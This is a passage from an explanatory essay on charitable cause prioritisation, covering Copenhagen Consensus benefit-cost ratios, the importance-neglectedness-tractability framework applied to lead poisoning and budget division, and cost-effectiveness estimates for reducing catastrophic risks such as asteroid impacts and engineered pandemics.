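If people earn a ninth of what Americans earn, the square root of that ratio is one third, and a life is valued at about 53 times local income. Dividing the value of a life by half of life expectancy gives the value of one year. In the study, this is $3,732 in 2023 and rises to $6,062 by 2030, because income is expected to grow quickly. Multiplying by the years that the victims would otherwise have lived, and discounting, gives $225.9 billion. Less missed work for patients and carers adds $41.7 billion, and savings on treatment add $7.7 billion.

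(225.9 + 41.7 + 7.7) ÷ 5.7 = 48

About 82 percent of the benefit is the value placed on life, so the ratio depends heavily on that choice. The ratio of 33 for agricultural research, by contrast, includes no value for lives saved. *Benefit–Cost Analysis of Increased Funding for Agricultural Research and Development* (Rosegrant, Wong and colleagues, 2023) estimated the gains to farmers and consumers from spending an extra $5.2 billion a year for 35 years. The next table changes one assumption at a time. The figures for agricultural research come from that paper. Those for bed nets, apart from the 48, are recalculated from the published totals.

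| Assumption | Bed nets | Agricultural research |
|---|---|---|
| As published, with an 8 percent discount rate | 48 | 33 |
| 5 percent discount rate | about 49 | 43 |
| 3 percent discount rate | about 50 | 52 |
| Half the value of life | 28 | 33 |
| $1,000 for each year of life | 15 to 19 | 33 |
| No value for life, only work and treatment costs | 9 | 33 |

The discount rate hardly affects the benefit-cost ratio of bed nets, because the costs and benefits fall within the same eight years. The estimates for nets at 3 and 5 percent assume that benefits rise fairly smoothly from $7 billion in 2023 to $106 billion in 2030, the figures given in the manuscript version of Shretta and Ngwafor's *Benefits and Costs of Scaling up Coverage and Use of Insecticide Treated Nets* (2023). New crop varieties take years to develop and spread, so a lower rate raises the ratio for research a great deal. Nets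 look much better than research at 8 percent, but the two are about equal at 3 percent. If a year of life is worth $1,000, the lower of the two values that the Center used in 2012, research is clearly ahead at either rate.

The cost per life saved is less sensitive. Dividing $5.7 billion by 1.34 million lives gives about $4,300, which is within GiveWell's usual range for its top charities. The two organisations used different methods, so their agreement is some reassurance about the health estimate. It could still be too high, since Shretta and Ngwafor Anye warn that resistance and worn-out nets may leave people less protected than they assumed. If the programme prevented half as many cases and deaths, the benefit-cost ratio would be 24. But they used the highest cost in their range, and using the lowest would raise their original ratio to 57.

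The estimate for agricultural research also has a weakness. A reviewer suggested assuming that better crops lower farmers' costs rather than raise their output. Both are reasonable ways to describe the same improvement, but the change cuts the benefit-cost ratio from 33 to 13, below the Center's minimum of 15.

### The panel and its budget

The development economist Jeffrey Sachs criticised the 2004 round in *Seeking a global solution*, soon after the results came out. The panel had no natural scientists or public health specialists, and economists had written nine of the ten main papers. Sachs also argued that five days was too short to judge 32 proposals. He thought these flaws affected the health rankings. The panel rated programmes against HIV/AIDS and malaria "very good" but basic health services only "fair", although, according to the main paper on disease, the programmes would not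 succeed without stronger health services.

Stokey's account offers a partial defence. The specialists were there to answer questions, and economists are trained to compare unlike benefits. The authors' ratio for basic health services was only 2.5 to 5.8, far below those for HIV/AIDS and malaria, so ranking these services lower did not require ignorance of medicine. But if HIV/AIDS and malaria programmes rely on clinics that somebody else pays for, their ratios are too high, and a public health specialist would have been well placed to notice this.

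Sachs also objected to the budget of $10 billion a year, which was 0.03 percent of rich countries' income. Those countries had already endorsed an aid target that would have added $140 billion a year. He argued that such a small budget favoured cheap, narrow projects, and that the promised money could have paid for both disease programmes and health systems. Lomborg's general answer is that money and attention will always be limited, so people need to know what to do first. Both have a point. A bigger budget would have funded more of the list, including basic health services, but it cannot justify a project whose costs exceed its benefits. It can also fund large projects that are useless unless finished.

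Later rounds partly addressed these objections. The budget rose to almost $19 billion a year in 2012, and the twelve policies of 2023 would cost $41 billion a year. The 2012 panel still consisted of five economists. But the Center has also run national exercises, and its panel in Ghana included the country's finance and planning ministers. In 2023, specialists in each field wrote the studies and outside experts reviewed them, in a process that took about two years.

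### The climate proposals

The three climate proposals in 2004 were a global carbon tax, the Kyoto treaty on emissions and a stricter policy based on a pessimistic forecast. With no discounting, which their author preferred, the benefit-cost ratios were 2.1, 1.8 and 3.8. At a 3 percent discount rate they fell to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3, and most of the panel used 5 percent. Sachs complained that the panel's "bad" rating contradicted the evidence it was given. The rating did contradict the author's conclusion, but it followed from the author's numbers at the discount rate most of the panel used.

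His other complaint is harder to answer. Both economists who criticised the climate paper supported a carbon tax that would start low and rise gradually. The panel was interested, but did not rank that option because nobody had examined it in detail. Sachs argued that, with more time, the headline might have been that the panel supported a carbon tax. One of the two critics, Robert Mendelsohn, also worried that "climate change was set up to fail". Stokey confirms that the panel did not consider climate change unimportant and would have viewed research into cleaner technology more favourably. The 2004 result is therefore evidence against three expensive policies, but only weak evidence about climate spending in general.

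The Center responded by considering more climate proposals. It held a separate round on climate in 2009 and commissioned four climate papers for 2012. One estimated that a tax of about $1.80 per ton of carbon would return between $1.50 and $9 per dollar, while a tax of $250 would return 2 to 12 cents. Another estimated that adapting to a warmer climate would return about $1.65 per dollar. Neither a carbon tax nor adaptation made the final list of thirty, but the panel funded the research on reflecting sunlight, and green energy research narrowly missed the budget.

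Estimates for adaptation have since risen. A 2026 report described by LSE found a median benefit-cost ratio of about 4. It covers different projects from the 2012 paper, so the rise does not prove that adaptation has become more cost-effective. A ratio of 4 is higher than those of several proposals that the 2004 panel rated "fair", but far below the minimum of 15 that the Center set in 2023.

### Side effects and linked problems

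The most detailed criticism of the 2008 round is Bach's (2008) *The Copenhagen Circle of Solutions*, a review for the Danish aid organisation DanChurchAid. Bach praised the research papers and their finding that almost every proposal was worth its cost, but called the ranking "at best a gimmick".

One reason was that the papers left out important effects. The paper on air pollution omitted damage to crops and the climate. The paper on terrorism counted deaths and lost output but not fear. The calculation for HIV/AIDS drugs omitted the clinics and staff needed to deliver them. The papers also used inconsistent values. Most priced a healthy year of life at $1,000 to $5,000, while the one on water and sanitation used ten times as much. The paper on diseases halved the loss from the death of a child under five, which made malaria control and vaccination look worse.

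Inconsistent values are fairly easy to fix, and the Center has largely done so by using the same discount rate and the same method of valuing life in all twelve of its 2023 studies. Missing side effects remain a problem. Rosegrant and colleagues left the benefits of preserved forests out of their main estimate, and calculated that including them would raise the ratio by 20 to 40 percent. An increase of that size would not matter in a comparison with a project whose ratio is 3, but it could change the order of two projects with similar ratios.

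Bach also argued that solutions depend on one another. Healthy children learn more at school, for example, and the oppression of women helps to spread HIV. Bach compared ranking such solutions separately to ranking the left leg above the right. The obvious reply is to treat projects that only work together as one project. The 2012 panel did something like this when it combined food supplements, treatment for worms and advice to parents into one package. The method works less well for a clinic that serves ten programmes, because there is no single correct way to divide the clinic's cost among them.

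Bach also pointed out that spending all $75 billion on the top solution would do less good than spreading it around. Bach thought this contradicted the whole idea of ranking, but a ranking does not require spending everything on the first item. The 2004 panel had already divided its money between three programmes, and the 2012 panel divided its budget between sixteen.

### Politics, averages and the people who benefit

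Freer trade has done well in these exercises because governments can remove a tariff at almost no direct cost, though doing so may be politically impossible. Stokey concedes that benefit-cost analysis neglects such obstacles, and several members of the 2004 panel ranked trade lower because they saw little point in promoting such an old idea. A donor can pay only for research or a campaign, not for the reform itself, and the reform's benefit-cost ratio does not include the chance that the campaign will succeed.

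The 2023 studies took more account of politics. The migration study assumed an increase of only 10 percent in skilled migration, which voters might tolerate. The trade study counted the losses of workers whose industries face new competition from imports. It found a benefit-cost ratio of 95 for the poorer half of the world but only 7 for rich countries, where almost all the losses fall. Counting these losses helps explain why trade deals are unpopular in rich countries, but it doesn't make their governments more likely to sign them.

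Many of the published ratios are averages that hide large differences in marginal return. The study of bed nets measures an addition to existing programmes, but its ratio of 48 is an average over the whole addition, and the figures for individual countries range from 9 to 128. Nutrition has an overall ratio of 18, but two of its five parts have ratios of 7.5 and 14, both below the Center's minimum. Rosegrant and colleagues deal with this better than most, because they report the return on each addition to their package. Making research more efficient, for example through faster plant breeding, returns 90 times its cost, while adding research by private companies returns 23 times its cost. These separate figures, unlike the overall ratio of 33, show that a donor who can pay for only part of the package should choose the efficiency measures over the private research.

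A benefit-cost ratio also counts a dollar the same no matter who receives it. The 2012 paper on adaptation estimated that, once people adjust to warming, rich countries would gain about 0.5 percent of their output and poor countries would lose almost 3 percent. If rich countries produce $50 trillion a year and poor countries $8 trillion, the rich gain about $250 billion and the poor lose less than $240 billion. The total then shows a small benefit from warming, which hardly anyone who cares about poverty would accept as a description of the outcome.

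The Center reduced this problem in 2023 by concentrating on low-income and lower-middle-income countries and giving a year of life the same value in all of them, so a life saved in Burundi counts for as much as one saved in Kenya. Other benefits still depend on income. In the study of bed nets, a day's illness costs more if the patient earns more, an adult without a job counts for half as much, and the lost time of a child under 15 counts for nothing. Online government purchasing has the highest ratio, 125. It saves money by lowering the prices that governments pay, so whether poor people gain from it depends on what governments do with the savings.

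## Screening whole problems and dividing a budget between them

The Copenhagen economists could compare bed nets with crop research because specialists had already estimated what each would cost and achieve. A funder considering an unfamiliar problem often has no such study, and may not know what the solutions are. It can still ask how much harm the problem does, how much money already goes towards it, and how much additional money would help. These are the problem's importance, neglectedness and tractability, and funders use them to decide which problems deserve a closer look.

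### The three-factor formula

Each factor has a definition in units:

- importance = good done per percent of the problem solved
- tractability = percent of the problem solved per percent increase in resources
- neglectedness = percent increase in resources per extra dollar

Multiplying the three factors cancels "percent of the problem solved" and "percent increase in resources", which leaves the good done per extra dollar. Neglectedness matters because an extra $1 million is a 10 percent increase for a problem that receives $10 million, but only a 0.1 percent increase for one that receives $1 billion.

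Plant's thesis chapter, *How should we prioritise among the world's problems?*, traces the idea to a checklist in a 2014 post on GiveWell's blog by the team that became Open Philanthropy. The checklist favoured problems that were big, neglected and tractable, but it had no rule for trading one quality against another. Later that year Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, arrived at something similar while trying to value research on problems of unknown difficulty. In Cotton-Barratt's model an extra dollar is worth kB/z, where B is the benefit of having the solution a year sooner, z is the total spent so far, and k depends on the chance of success. B corresponds to importance, 1/z to neglectedness and k to tractability.

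80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice to people who want to do good, turned the checklist into a scoring system. According to *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, the organisation replaced a qualitative score for tractability with the percentage of the problem that doubling the resources would solve.

### Lead poisoning

Open Philanthropy used the three factors to assess lead exposure, which raises the risk of heart and kidney disease and harms children's brains. The Global Burden of Disease study for 2019 attributed about 900,000 deaths and 22 million lost years of healthy life (DALYs) a year to lead, over 95 percent of them outside rich countries. Solving 1 percent of the problem would save 220,000 years of healthy life annually. Open Philanthropy estimated relevant spending at $10 million to $15 million a year, so a 1 percent increase from the $12.5 million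 midpoint would cost $125,000.

Tractability is harder to estimate. The best evidence comes from Bangladesh, where some producers brightened turmeric with lead chromate. Researchers tested spices in markets and pressed suppliers to stop, and the government fined offenders. The share of contaminated samples fell from 47 percent in 2019 to zero in 2021, and Coefficient Giving cites a follow-up study in which blood lead levels fell by roughly 30 percent. Campaigners have also helped governments in Malawi and Pakistan regulate lead paint.

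We can't tell from these successes what doubling spending would achieve worldwide, but we can use the formula to calculate how much it would need to achieve. The table includes only one year of benefits, which is cautious because a ban on lead paint could protect children for decades.

| Share of the problem that doubled spending solves | Healthy years gained | Cost per healthy year |
|---|---|---|
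| 0.1 percent | 22,000 | $568 |
| 1 percent | 220,000 | $57 |
| 10 percent | 2.2 million | $6 |

To meet Coefficient Giving's current funding bar of $100 per healthy year, doubled spending would have to solve about 0.6 percent of the problem. Bangladesh has about 2 percent of the world's population. If it also has 2 percent of the world's harm from lead, and if blood lead and the resulting harm both fell by 30 percent nationwide, the turmeric campaign alone solved about 0.6 percent of the problem. That is encouraging, but contaminated turmeric may have been an unusually easy target. Open Philanthropy admitted it did not have a good sense of how much each source contributes to the lead in people's blood.

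The 2021 edition of the Global Burden of Disease study raised the estimated death toll from lead exposure to 1.57 million, and a World Bank estimate that includes more of the ways lead can kill is 5.5 million. Spending has also grown. In 2024, Coefficient Giving launched the Lead Exposure Action Fund, which spent $42 million in its first year. If all of that came on top of the earlier $12.5 million, doubling the total would now cost about $55 million. If DALYs have risen in line with deaths, to about 38 million, doubled spending would have to solve 1.4 percent of the problem to meet the same bar. That percentage is higher than it was in 2019 because spending has grown faster than DALYs.

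A quicker screen compares spending with harm and leaves out tractability. The next table uses figures that Open Philanthropy published in 2023, before the new fund existed. The last column divides spending by deaths.

| Problem | Deaths per year | Philanthropy and aid per year | Spending per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV/AIDS | 0.9 million | $10 billion | $11,000 |
| Malaria | 0.6 million | $2.5 billion | $4,200 |
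| Tuberculosis | 1.2 million | $2 billion | $1,700 |
| Lead exposure | 0.9 million | $10–15 million | $11–17 |
| Air pollution in India | 1.7 million | $10–20 million | $6–12 |
| Alcohol | 2.4 million | $5–10 million | $2–4 |

Differences of a hundredfold or more suggest that donors have not funded cheap opportunities somewhere in the lower half of the table. These differences don't show that alcohol should come first, because people may be much more resistant to attempts to stop them from drinking than to attempts to take lead out of their spices.

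80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* scores scale, neglectedness and tractability logarithmically, so that two extra points mean ten times as much. Adding the three scores is therefore equivalent to multiplying the original numbers. The 2019 figures give lead about 10.7 for scale, 7.8 for neglectedness, and 4 for tractability if doubling spending would solve 1 percent of the problem. The total of 22.5 corresponds to roughly 1,800 healthy years gained for each extra person who works on the problem. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in a ranking only if two problems differ by at least four points, or a factor of 100, and treats a gap of three or less as a close call. Its scores sometimes imply that one problem is 10,000 times as good to work on as another, but it doesn't believe the real differences are that large.

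### Why the next dollar usually does less

A common assumption is that returns are logarithmic, which means that each doubling of total spending adds the same amount of good. Going from $10 million to $20 million then achieves as much as going from $100 million to $200 million, and the next dollar does a tenth as much good at $100 million as at $10 million.

Cotton-Barratt explains why research or lobbying might follow this pattern. Imagine a field with ten projects that cost $1 million each, ten that cost $10 million and ten that cost $100 million, all equally valuable. Funders who start with the cheapest spend $10 million on the first ten, $100 million on the next ten and $1 billion on the last ten. The explanation assumes that harder projects are no more valuable on average than easy ones, and that no single project is worth far more than the rest. *The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt,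 2015) reports that the pattern fits data on drug approvals and historical research progress, among other things.

The logarithmic approximation is least accurate at the beginning and end of a field. In one of Cotton-Barratt's simulations, a field has 100 problems, each 5 percent harder than the last, and researchers who can't tell which are easy work on all of them at once. If returns were logarithmic, the value of the next dollar would halve as spending rose from 1,000 units to 2,000. In the simulation it falls by a factor of only 1.4, because few unsolved problems remain and each gets a larger share of the money. With 200 problems the factor is 1.9, close to the predicted 2.

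A single problem can also have logarithmic returns in expectation, if nobody knows whether it will take twice as much work as people have already done or a thousand times as much. Cotton-Barratt applies this to nuclear fusion, using round numbers: $5 billion of research a year, a benefit of $1 trillion a year from success, and a 50 percent chance of success by the time funders have spent 100 times as much as they have so far. The expected benefit per extra dollar is

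(0.5 × $1,000 billion) ÷ ($5 billion × ln 100) = $22

Someone much more pessimistic might think that a 50 percent chance of success requires 10,000 times as much spending, rather than 100 times. The logarithm of that multiple only doubles, from 4.6 to 9.2, so the benefit falls to $11.

*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* extends this argument. Take a problem that has a 10 percent chance of being solved if resources double. A problem ten times less tractable would need about ten doublings, or 1,000 times the resources, for the same chance, and most problems that people can solve at all are easier than that. A problem ten times more tractable would be completely solved by one doubling, which is rare. If so, rankings should depend mostly on importance and neglectedness, which vary far more. This helps because tractability is the hardest factor to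 estimate. But the argument applies only when somebody has a plausible plan. For example, no one should expect a doubling of spending on teleportation to solve even a thousandth of the problem.

### Dividing a budget

If the last dollar a funder spent on one problem did more good than the last dollar it spent on another, the funder could have done better by moving some money from the second to the first. When returns diminish, the best division therefore equalizes the marginal return across all the problems that receive money. Open Philanthropy aimed for this balance across its health and development work.

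Suppose three problems have logarithmic returns with weights 6, 3 and 1. Spending x on a problem with weight w produces w × ln(x) units of good, so the marginal return is w ÷ x. Marginal returns are equal when spending is proportional to the weights, so the ideal split of a budget of 100 is 60, 30 and 10. The philosopher Toby Ord proposes a similar proportional rule for dividing resources between risks. Real donors, however, arrive after others have already spent money.

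| | Problem A | Problem B | Problem C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Ideal split of 100 | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Amount others already spend | 70 | 5 | 5 |
| Marginal return at that level | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Gift from a donor with 20 | 0 | 17.5 | 2.5 |
| Gift from a donor with 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A donor with 20 would like to bring total spending on A, B and C to 60, 30 and 10, but others have already spent 70 on A, and the donor can't take back the extra 10. That leaves 30 for B and C together, including the 5 that others already provide for each. Dividing the 30 in the ratio 3 to 1 brings B to 22.5 and C to 7.5, so the donor gives 17.5 to B and 2.5 to C. The marginal return for both is then 0.13, still above A's 0.09. If the donor copied the ideal split instead, giving 12 to A, 6 to B and 2 to C, the money would do about a quarter less good.

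A donor with 1 unit does best to give it all to B. This lowers the marginal return there only from 0.6 to 0.5, which is still more than twice the return for C. B remains the best choice for the first 10 units of new money, after which C starts to receive a share. A gets nothing until new donations reach about 37 units, even though it is the most important of the three problems.

### Giving everything to one charity

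Landsburg's *Giving your all* (1997) used the same reasoning to argue that small donors should pick one charity. An investor who buys shares in one technology company has less need for more technology shares, so it makes sense to buy something else next. But someone who gives $100 to CARE, a charity that fights hunger, has hardly changed the amount of hunger in the world, so if CARE was the best place for the first $100, it is still the best place for the second.

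Landsburg offers a test for people who plan to give to CARE today and to the American Cancer Society tomorrow. Suppose they learn that a stranger has just given $100 to CARE. Few would skip their own gift to CARE and give to the American Cancer Society instead. But CARE can do the same things with a stranger's $100 as with theirs, so their own first gift shouldn't make them switch either. Small gifts leave each charity's marginal return almost unchanged, so the good they do is the sum of each gift multiplied by its charity's marginal return. For a fixed total, that sum is largest when all the money goes to the charity with the highest marginal return.

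The argument for giving to only one charity assumes a fixed total. Salmon, in *On giving to charity*, replies that people don't set aside a fixed sum and then divide it. Someone who gives $100 to CARE and then $50 to a cancer charity after a friend's appeal might not otherwise have given that $50 to CARE. Telling this donor to choose one charity could cost the cancer charity $50 without raising any more for CARE. This is a good reason not to scold people for splitting their gifts, but it doesn't apply to a donor who has already decided how much to give.

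Landsburg also concluded that people who split their donations care more about feeling good than about doing good. *Scattershot and Worthy Causes* (2006) objects that nothing in the argument supports this, and that seems right. The mathematics can show that splitting a gift achieves less, but people may split their gifts because they haven't thought of the mathematics or because they feel they owe something to both groups.

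Uncertainty about which charity is best is a weaker reason to split donations than it seems. Giving What We Can's *Should you only donate to one charity?* compares the choice to buying lottery tickets, one with a 60 percent chance of winning and the other with 50 percent. The second might win when the first loses, but a buyer who wants the best chance should still spend everything on the first. Investors spread their money because losing all of it would hurt them badly. People who need help don't depend on one small donor's choices, and the variety of other donors' gifts already protects them.

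The case for concentration fails when a gift is large enough to change the marginal return. *Philanthropic diversification* notes that this can happen when the donor is very large or the charity is very small. Many small donors following the same advice can have the same effect. If 100 people each give 1 unit to problem B without knowing about each other's gifts, total spending on B rises to 105 and its marginal return falls to 0.03, a third of the return for A. Together they do about 17 percent less good than if they had coordinated. 80,000 Hours therefore advises large groups to spread out across problems, even though each person can focus on only one or two. Small donors can do this by checking how much money a problem has received recently, or by giving through a fund that divides the total for them.

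### Counting the same thing twice

The formula works only if the user keeps to its definitions. Suppose two problems are equally large, one receives $10 million a year and the other $100 million, and a 1 percent increase in spending solves 0.1 percent of either. An extra $1 million increases spending on the first by 10 percent and solves 1 percent of it, but increases spending on the second by only 1 percent and solves 0.1 percent of it, so the money does ten times as much good on the neglected problem. Many people instead take tractability to mean how much progress the next million dollars would make. By that measure the neglected problem is already ten times as tractable, and multiplying by neglectedness as well makes it look a hundred times better.

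How broadly a problem is defined can also distort the result. 80,000 Hours points out that malaria will look more pressing than global health as a whole, because it is an especially promising part of global health. The distortion is greater if an analyst counts the benefits of a broad mission but only the spending on a narrow one. Ageing, for example, contributes to almost two thirds of ill health, and few institutes study its causes directly, but much ordinary biomedical research also helps to explain it. An analyst can leave that research out of the spending total, as long as the tractability estimate accounts for other scientists having already tried many of the promising ideas.

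The rule that tractability varies by at most a factor of 100 makes it easy to inflate a score by accident. Suppose a programme can vaccinate 100 people in a peaceful town. An analyst then redefines the problem to include another 100,000 people in a war zone, whom nobody can reach. The problem is now about 1,000 times as important and no less neglected. If the analyst assumes that tractability has fallen by a factor of 100 at most, the programme appears at least ten times as good, although it will still vaccinate the same 100 people. Counting only the part of the problem that the money could affect avoids this error.

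### Thresholds and increasing returns

Some projects achieve little until they are nearly complete. A commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of a COVID-19 vaccine. When the disease appeared, the problem was completely neglected because nobody had spent anything on a vaccine. But raising spending from $1 million to $2 million had no real chance of getting doses to billions of people, whereas raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion did. Partial success can even be harmful. *On Charities and Linear Utility*, a debate about splitting donations, mentions that the oral polio vaccine can cause rare outbreaks of paralytic polio, which tend to occur where few people have received it.

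Equal marginal returns are a poor guide in such cases. If two projects each need $10 million to achieve anything and a funder has only $10 million, giving $5 million to each makes their marginal returns equal, at zero, and wastes all the money. The funder should fully fund one project and give nothing to the other. A small donor can still contribute if others are likely to provide the rest. And if nobody knows where the threshold lies, each dollar may have the same chance of being the one that crosses it, which makes expected returns roughly constant instead of diminishing.

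80,000 Hours thinks that increasing returns are more common within organisations than across whole problems. That is plausible for a broad field with many separate projects, but less so for a campaign to pass one law or eradicate one disease. A funder should therefore check what the money will pay for before assuming that a neglected problem offers high returns.

### When neglect is a warning

A problem may receive little money because other funders have looked at it and found nothing useful to do. Many scientists think ageing is very hard to slow, which partly explains why so few work on it. Another commenter on the tractability argument looked into helping people adapt to extreme heat and ruled it out for donations after failing to find any organisation that worked on it. A donor could create one, but the first few million dollars would go towards building the organisation rather than protecting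 people from heat.

Neglect is a better sign that a problem is worth funding when the reason for it has nothing to do with whether money would help. Lead poisoning mostly harms people in poor countries, who have little influence over donors in rich ones. Farm animals are a more extreme case. Open Philanthropy estimated that American animal shelters raise about $431 for each animal they take in, while groups that campaign for farm animals raise about one cent for each animal farmed. Anyone who thinks a chicken's suffering matters even slightly has reason to expect cheap opportunities there, because most donors aren't looking for them, but these figures won't persuade someone who gives animals no weight.

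A problem that looks hopeless can also become tractable later. Coefficient Giving supported campaigns for more housing in American cities when the cause looked politically difficult, and the campaigners later won major reforms in New York and California. It now gives tractability somewhat less weight than in its early years, because it has found such changes hard to predict. It also funds work on crowded problems if they are important enough, since a popular field can contain neglected projects. These are reasonable lessons from experience, though people remember long shots that succeeded more easily than those that failed.

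### Estimating the next dollar directly

Because the units cancel, anyone who knows all three factors knows the marginal return. A funder who can estimate that return directly doesn't need to know the size of the whole problem or the total spending on it. Britain's National Health Service considers a treatment cost-effective at up to about £20,000 (roughly $25,000) per year of healthy life, while Coefficient Giving's bar is $100. A donor can see from those two figures that the next dollar should probably go abroad, without calculating the total illness in Britain or Malawi. Estimating the return directly also doesn't require assuming that returns diminish.

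Plant goes further and argues that ranking problems means ranking their best known solutions. Any realistic figure for tractability has to come from something people could do, so "poverty is a higher priority than climate change" means that the best known ways to reduce poverty do more good per dollar than the best known ways to limit climate change. A funder can judge a problem as a whole only when it can rule out every solution at once. That might be because nothing would work (Plant's example is gun control in the United States), because others will solve the problem anyway (a drowning child whom somebody else is already rescuing), or because the problem is too small to matter (a rare species of beetle).

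This criticism applies more to final decisions than to early research, because nobody can directly estimate the value of every possible project. Coefficient Giving says it has investigated hundreds of causes since 2012, from traffic safety to geomagnetic storms. It starts with a brief review and expert interviews, and does a fuller study only if the problem looks promising. Lead exposure passed the early stages, and Coefficient Giving can now estimate the value of individual grants in that area. For example, it expects a grant for a paint scanner to add a year of healthy life for about $15. That estimate is a better guide to what the next dollar would achieve than the $57 in the table above, which rests on a guess about the effect of doubling spending.

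The greater danger is with problems that fail the first review. A funder that has set a problem aside has little reason to keep looking for solutions to it, so it may never learn that it missed a good one. Plant suspects this is partly why people who use the method have overlooked mental health.

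## Valuing a small cut in the chance of catastrophe

Researchers can check whether a programme against lead poisoning works by testing people's blood, but if no nuclear war happens, they can't tell whether a programme against nuclear war prevented one or made no difference. Analysts still value programmes against nuclear war much as GiveWell values malaria medicine, by adding up small reductions in many people's risk of death. The children in a malaria programme face mostly separate risks, so the medicine saves some of them every year. But a global catastrophe would threaten everybody at once, so a programme to prevent it will most likely save nobody and might save billions.

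### The calculation

A global catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that would do severe harm worldwide. To value a programme that reduces such a risk, an analyst needs four numbers: the chance of the event (p), the number of people it would kill (D), the fraction of that chance the programme would remove (r) and the programme's cost (C).

cost per expected life saved = C ÷ (p × r × D)

Suppose an event has a 1 percent chance of happening and would kill all 8 billion people. A $10 billion programme removes a tenth of the risk, lowering the chance to 0.9 percent. That saves 8 million lives on average, at $1,250 each, which is less than half the low end of GiveWell's range for the cost of saving a life through its top charities. If the programme removes only a thousandth of the risk, each life costs $125,000, more than twenty times the high end of that range.

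*The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* puts the world's average age at 38 and life expectancy at 70.5, so in a sudden extinction each person would lose about 32.5 years on average. On that basis, the programme costs about $38 per year of life in the first case and $3,800 in the second. Coefficient Giving's bar for health funding is $100 per year of life, which the programme meets only in the first case.

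The fraction removed, r, is usually the least known of the four numbers. The cost is in the programme's budget, and the number of deaths can't exceed the world's population. Estimates of the chance vary a lot, but they draw on past wars, near misses and laboratory accidents. To estimate r, an analyst has to compare the world with the programme to the world without it, and there are no past global catastrophes to show how often such programmes work. It is also easy to mistake r for a cut in percentage points. Cutting a 1 percent chance by 1 percent leaves 0.99 percent, while cutting it by 1 percentage point leaves zero.

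### Asteroids

Asteroids are the best understood of these threats, because astronomers can count them. *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (Matheny, 2007) used them as a test case and estimated the cost-effectiveness of a hypothetical defence system. *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?* (Newberry, 2021) did the same for the surveys that astronomers have carried out since the mid-1990s. These surveys have cost about $600 million and tracked over 95 percent of the nearby asteroids at least a kilometre across.

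Before the surveys, the chance that an asteroid between 1 and 10 kilometres across would hit the Earth within a century was about 1 in 5,000. NASA estimated that such an impact could kill a quarter of humanity, which Newberry takes to be 1.9 billion people. Newberry assumes that advance warning would give people a 5 percent chance of preventing those deaths. Multiplying the three numbers gives an expected 19,000 lives saved, at about $31,600 each.

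The 5 percent is a placeholder, since nobody has ever averted an impact. According to AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation*, Matheny assumed that asteroid defence would be 50 percent effective. Using 50 percent in Newberry's calculation lowers the cost to about $3,200 per life, which is close to the cost for GiveWell's best charities.

Further spending would save far fewer lives per dollar. Astronomers have found no large asteroid on course to hit the Earth, and the remaining chance of an impact this century is about 1 in 120,000. Newberry estimates that finding any asteroids they have missed would cost $1.2 billion, or $75,000 per life saved. That figure assumes that finding an asteroid is enough to prevent the deaths. If finding it has only a 5 percent chance of preventing them, as in the earlier calculation, the cost is $1.5 million per life.

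Calculations that start from the value of a statistical life can still justify large budgets. Boslough (2019) describes a rough estimate by the astronomer Martin Rees that asteroid defence is worth $1 billion a year, assuming that an impact kills a billion people every few million years and that each life is worth several million dollars. Matheny calculated that $16 billion to $32 billion a year would be justified even if humanity were going to die out within a generation anyway. But Open Philanthropy's *asteroid detection* cites a 2010 official report that put the remaining risk at an average of 91 deaths a year. If spending prevented all of them, each life saved would cost $11 million at $1 billion a year and $176 million at $16 billion, so Matheny's calculation must start from a much higher risk.

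### Engineered pandemics

Researchers can't look for a disease that nobody has made yet the way astronomers look for asteroids. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) therefore used three methods to estimate the chance that biological weapons or accidents will cause human extinction.

The first was a survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophes, in which the median estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 were 0.05 percent for a natural pandemic and 2 percent for an engineered one. The second started from an official risk assessment of research that makes viruses more dangerous. Millett and Snyder-Beattie scaled up its estimate to include deliberate misuse and laboratories outside the United States, which gave a 0.016 to 0.8 percent chance of a pandemic each year. They assumed that 1 in 10,000 of these pandemics would end in extinction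 or permanent collapse, a figure they call "somewhat arbitrary".

The third way was to extrapolate from past attacks and wars. Among biological and chemical attacks, those that kill ten times as many people are about a third as common. If that pattern continues far beyond anything on record, about 1 attack in 70,000 would kill more than 5 billion people. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed one attack a year and a 10 percent chance that an attack on that scale would lead to extinction.

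They applied all three estimates to the same programme, which would bring every country's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards. Running it for a century would cost about $250 billion. They assumed it would remove only 1 percent of the extinction risk, because anyone trying to kill everybody would design the disease to defeat medical defences.

| Source of the estimate | Chance of extinction in a century | Cost per year of life, discounted at 5 percent | Cost per year of life, counting all future people |
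|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.05 to 2 percent | $1,300 to $52,000 | 13 cents to $5 |
| Virus research | 0.00016 to 0.008 percent | $330,000 to $16 million | $31 to $1,600 |
| Past attacks and wars | 0.005 to 0.014 percent | $190,000 to $500,000 | $18 to $50 |

Discounting at 5 percent gives the distant future almost no weight, so the third column mostly reflects people alive now and their near descendants. On that basis, the programme costs less than $100,000 per year of life only if the survey is right. That figure is a common limit for health spending in rich countries. The highest estimate of the risk is 12,500 times the lowest. The low estimates extrapolate from a period when hardly anyone could engineer a pathogen, so they may well be too low. The survey was informal, and its respondents were attending a conference on global catastrophes, so they probably worry about them more than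 most experts do.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie conclude that reducing extinction risk is at least 100 times as cost-effective as reducing smaller biological attacks, but their comparison leaves out natural pandemics. The World Bank, whose cost estimate they used, expected the same spending on health systems to prevent at least a fifth of pandemics, and that may be the best reason to pay for them.

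### Where the probabilities come from

The most widely used figures are the philosopher Toby Ord's judgements. In a 2020 book, he estimated the existential risk from several threats over the next hundred years, meaning the chance of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, present Ord's estimates alongside surveys and predictions from Metaculus, an online forecasting community.

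| Threat | Ord's existential risk over 100 years | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|
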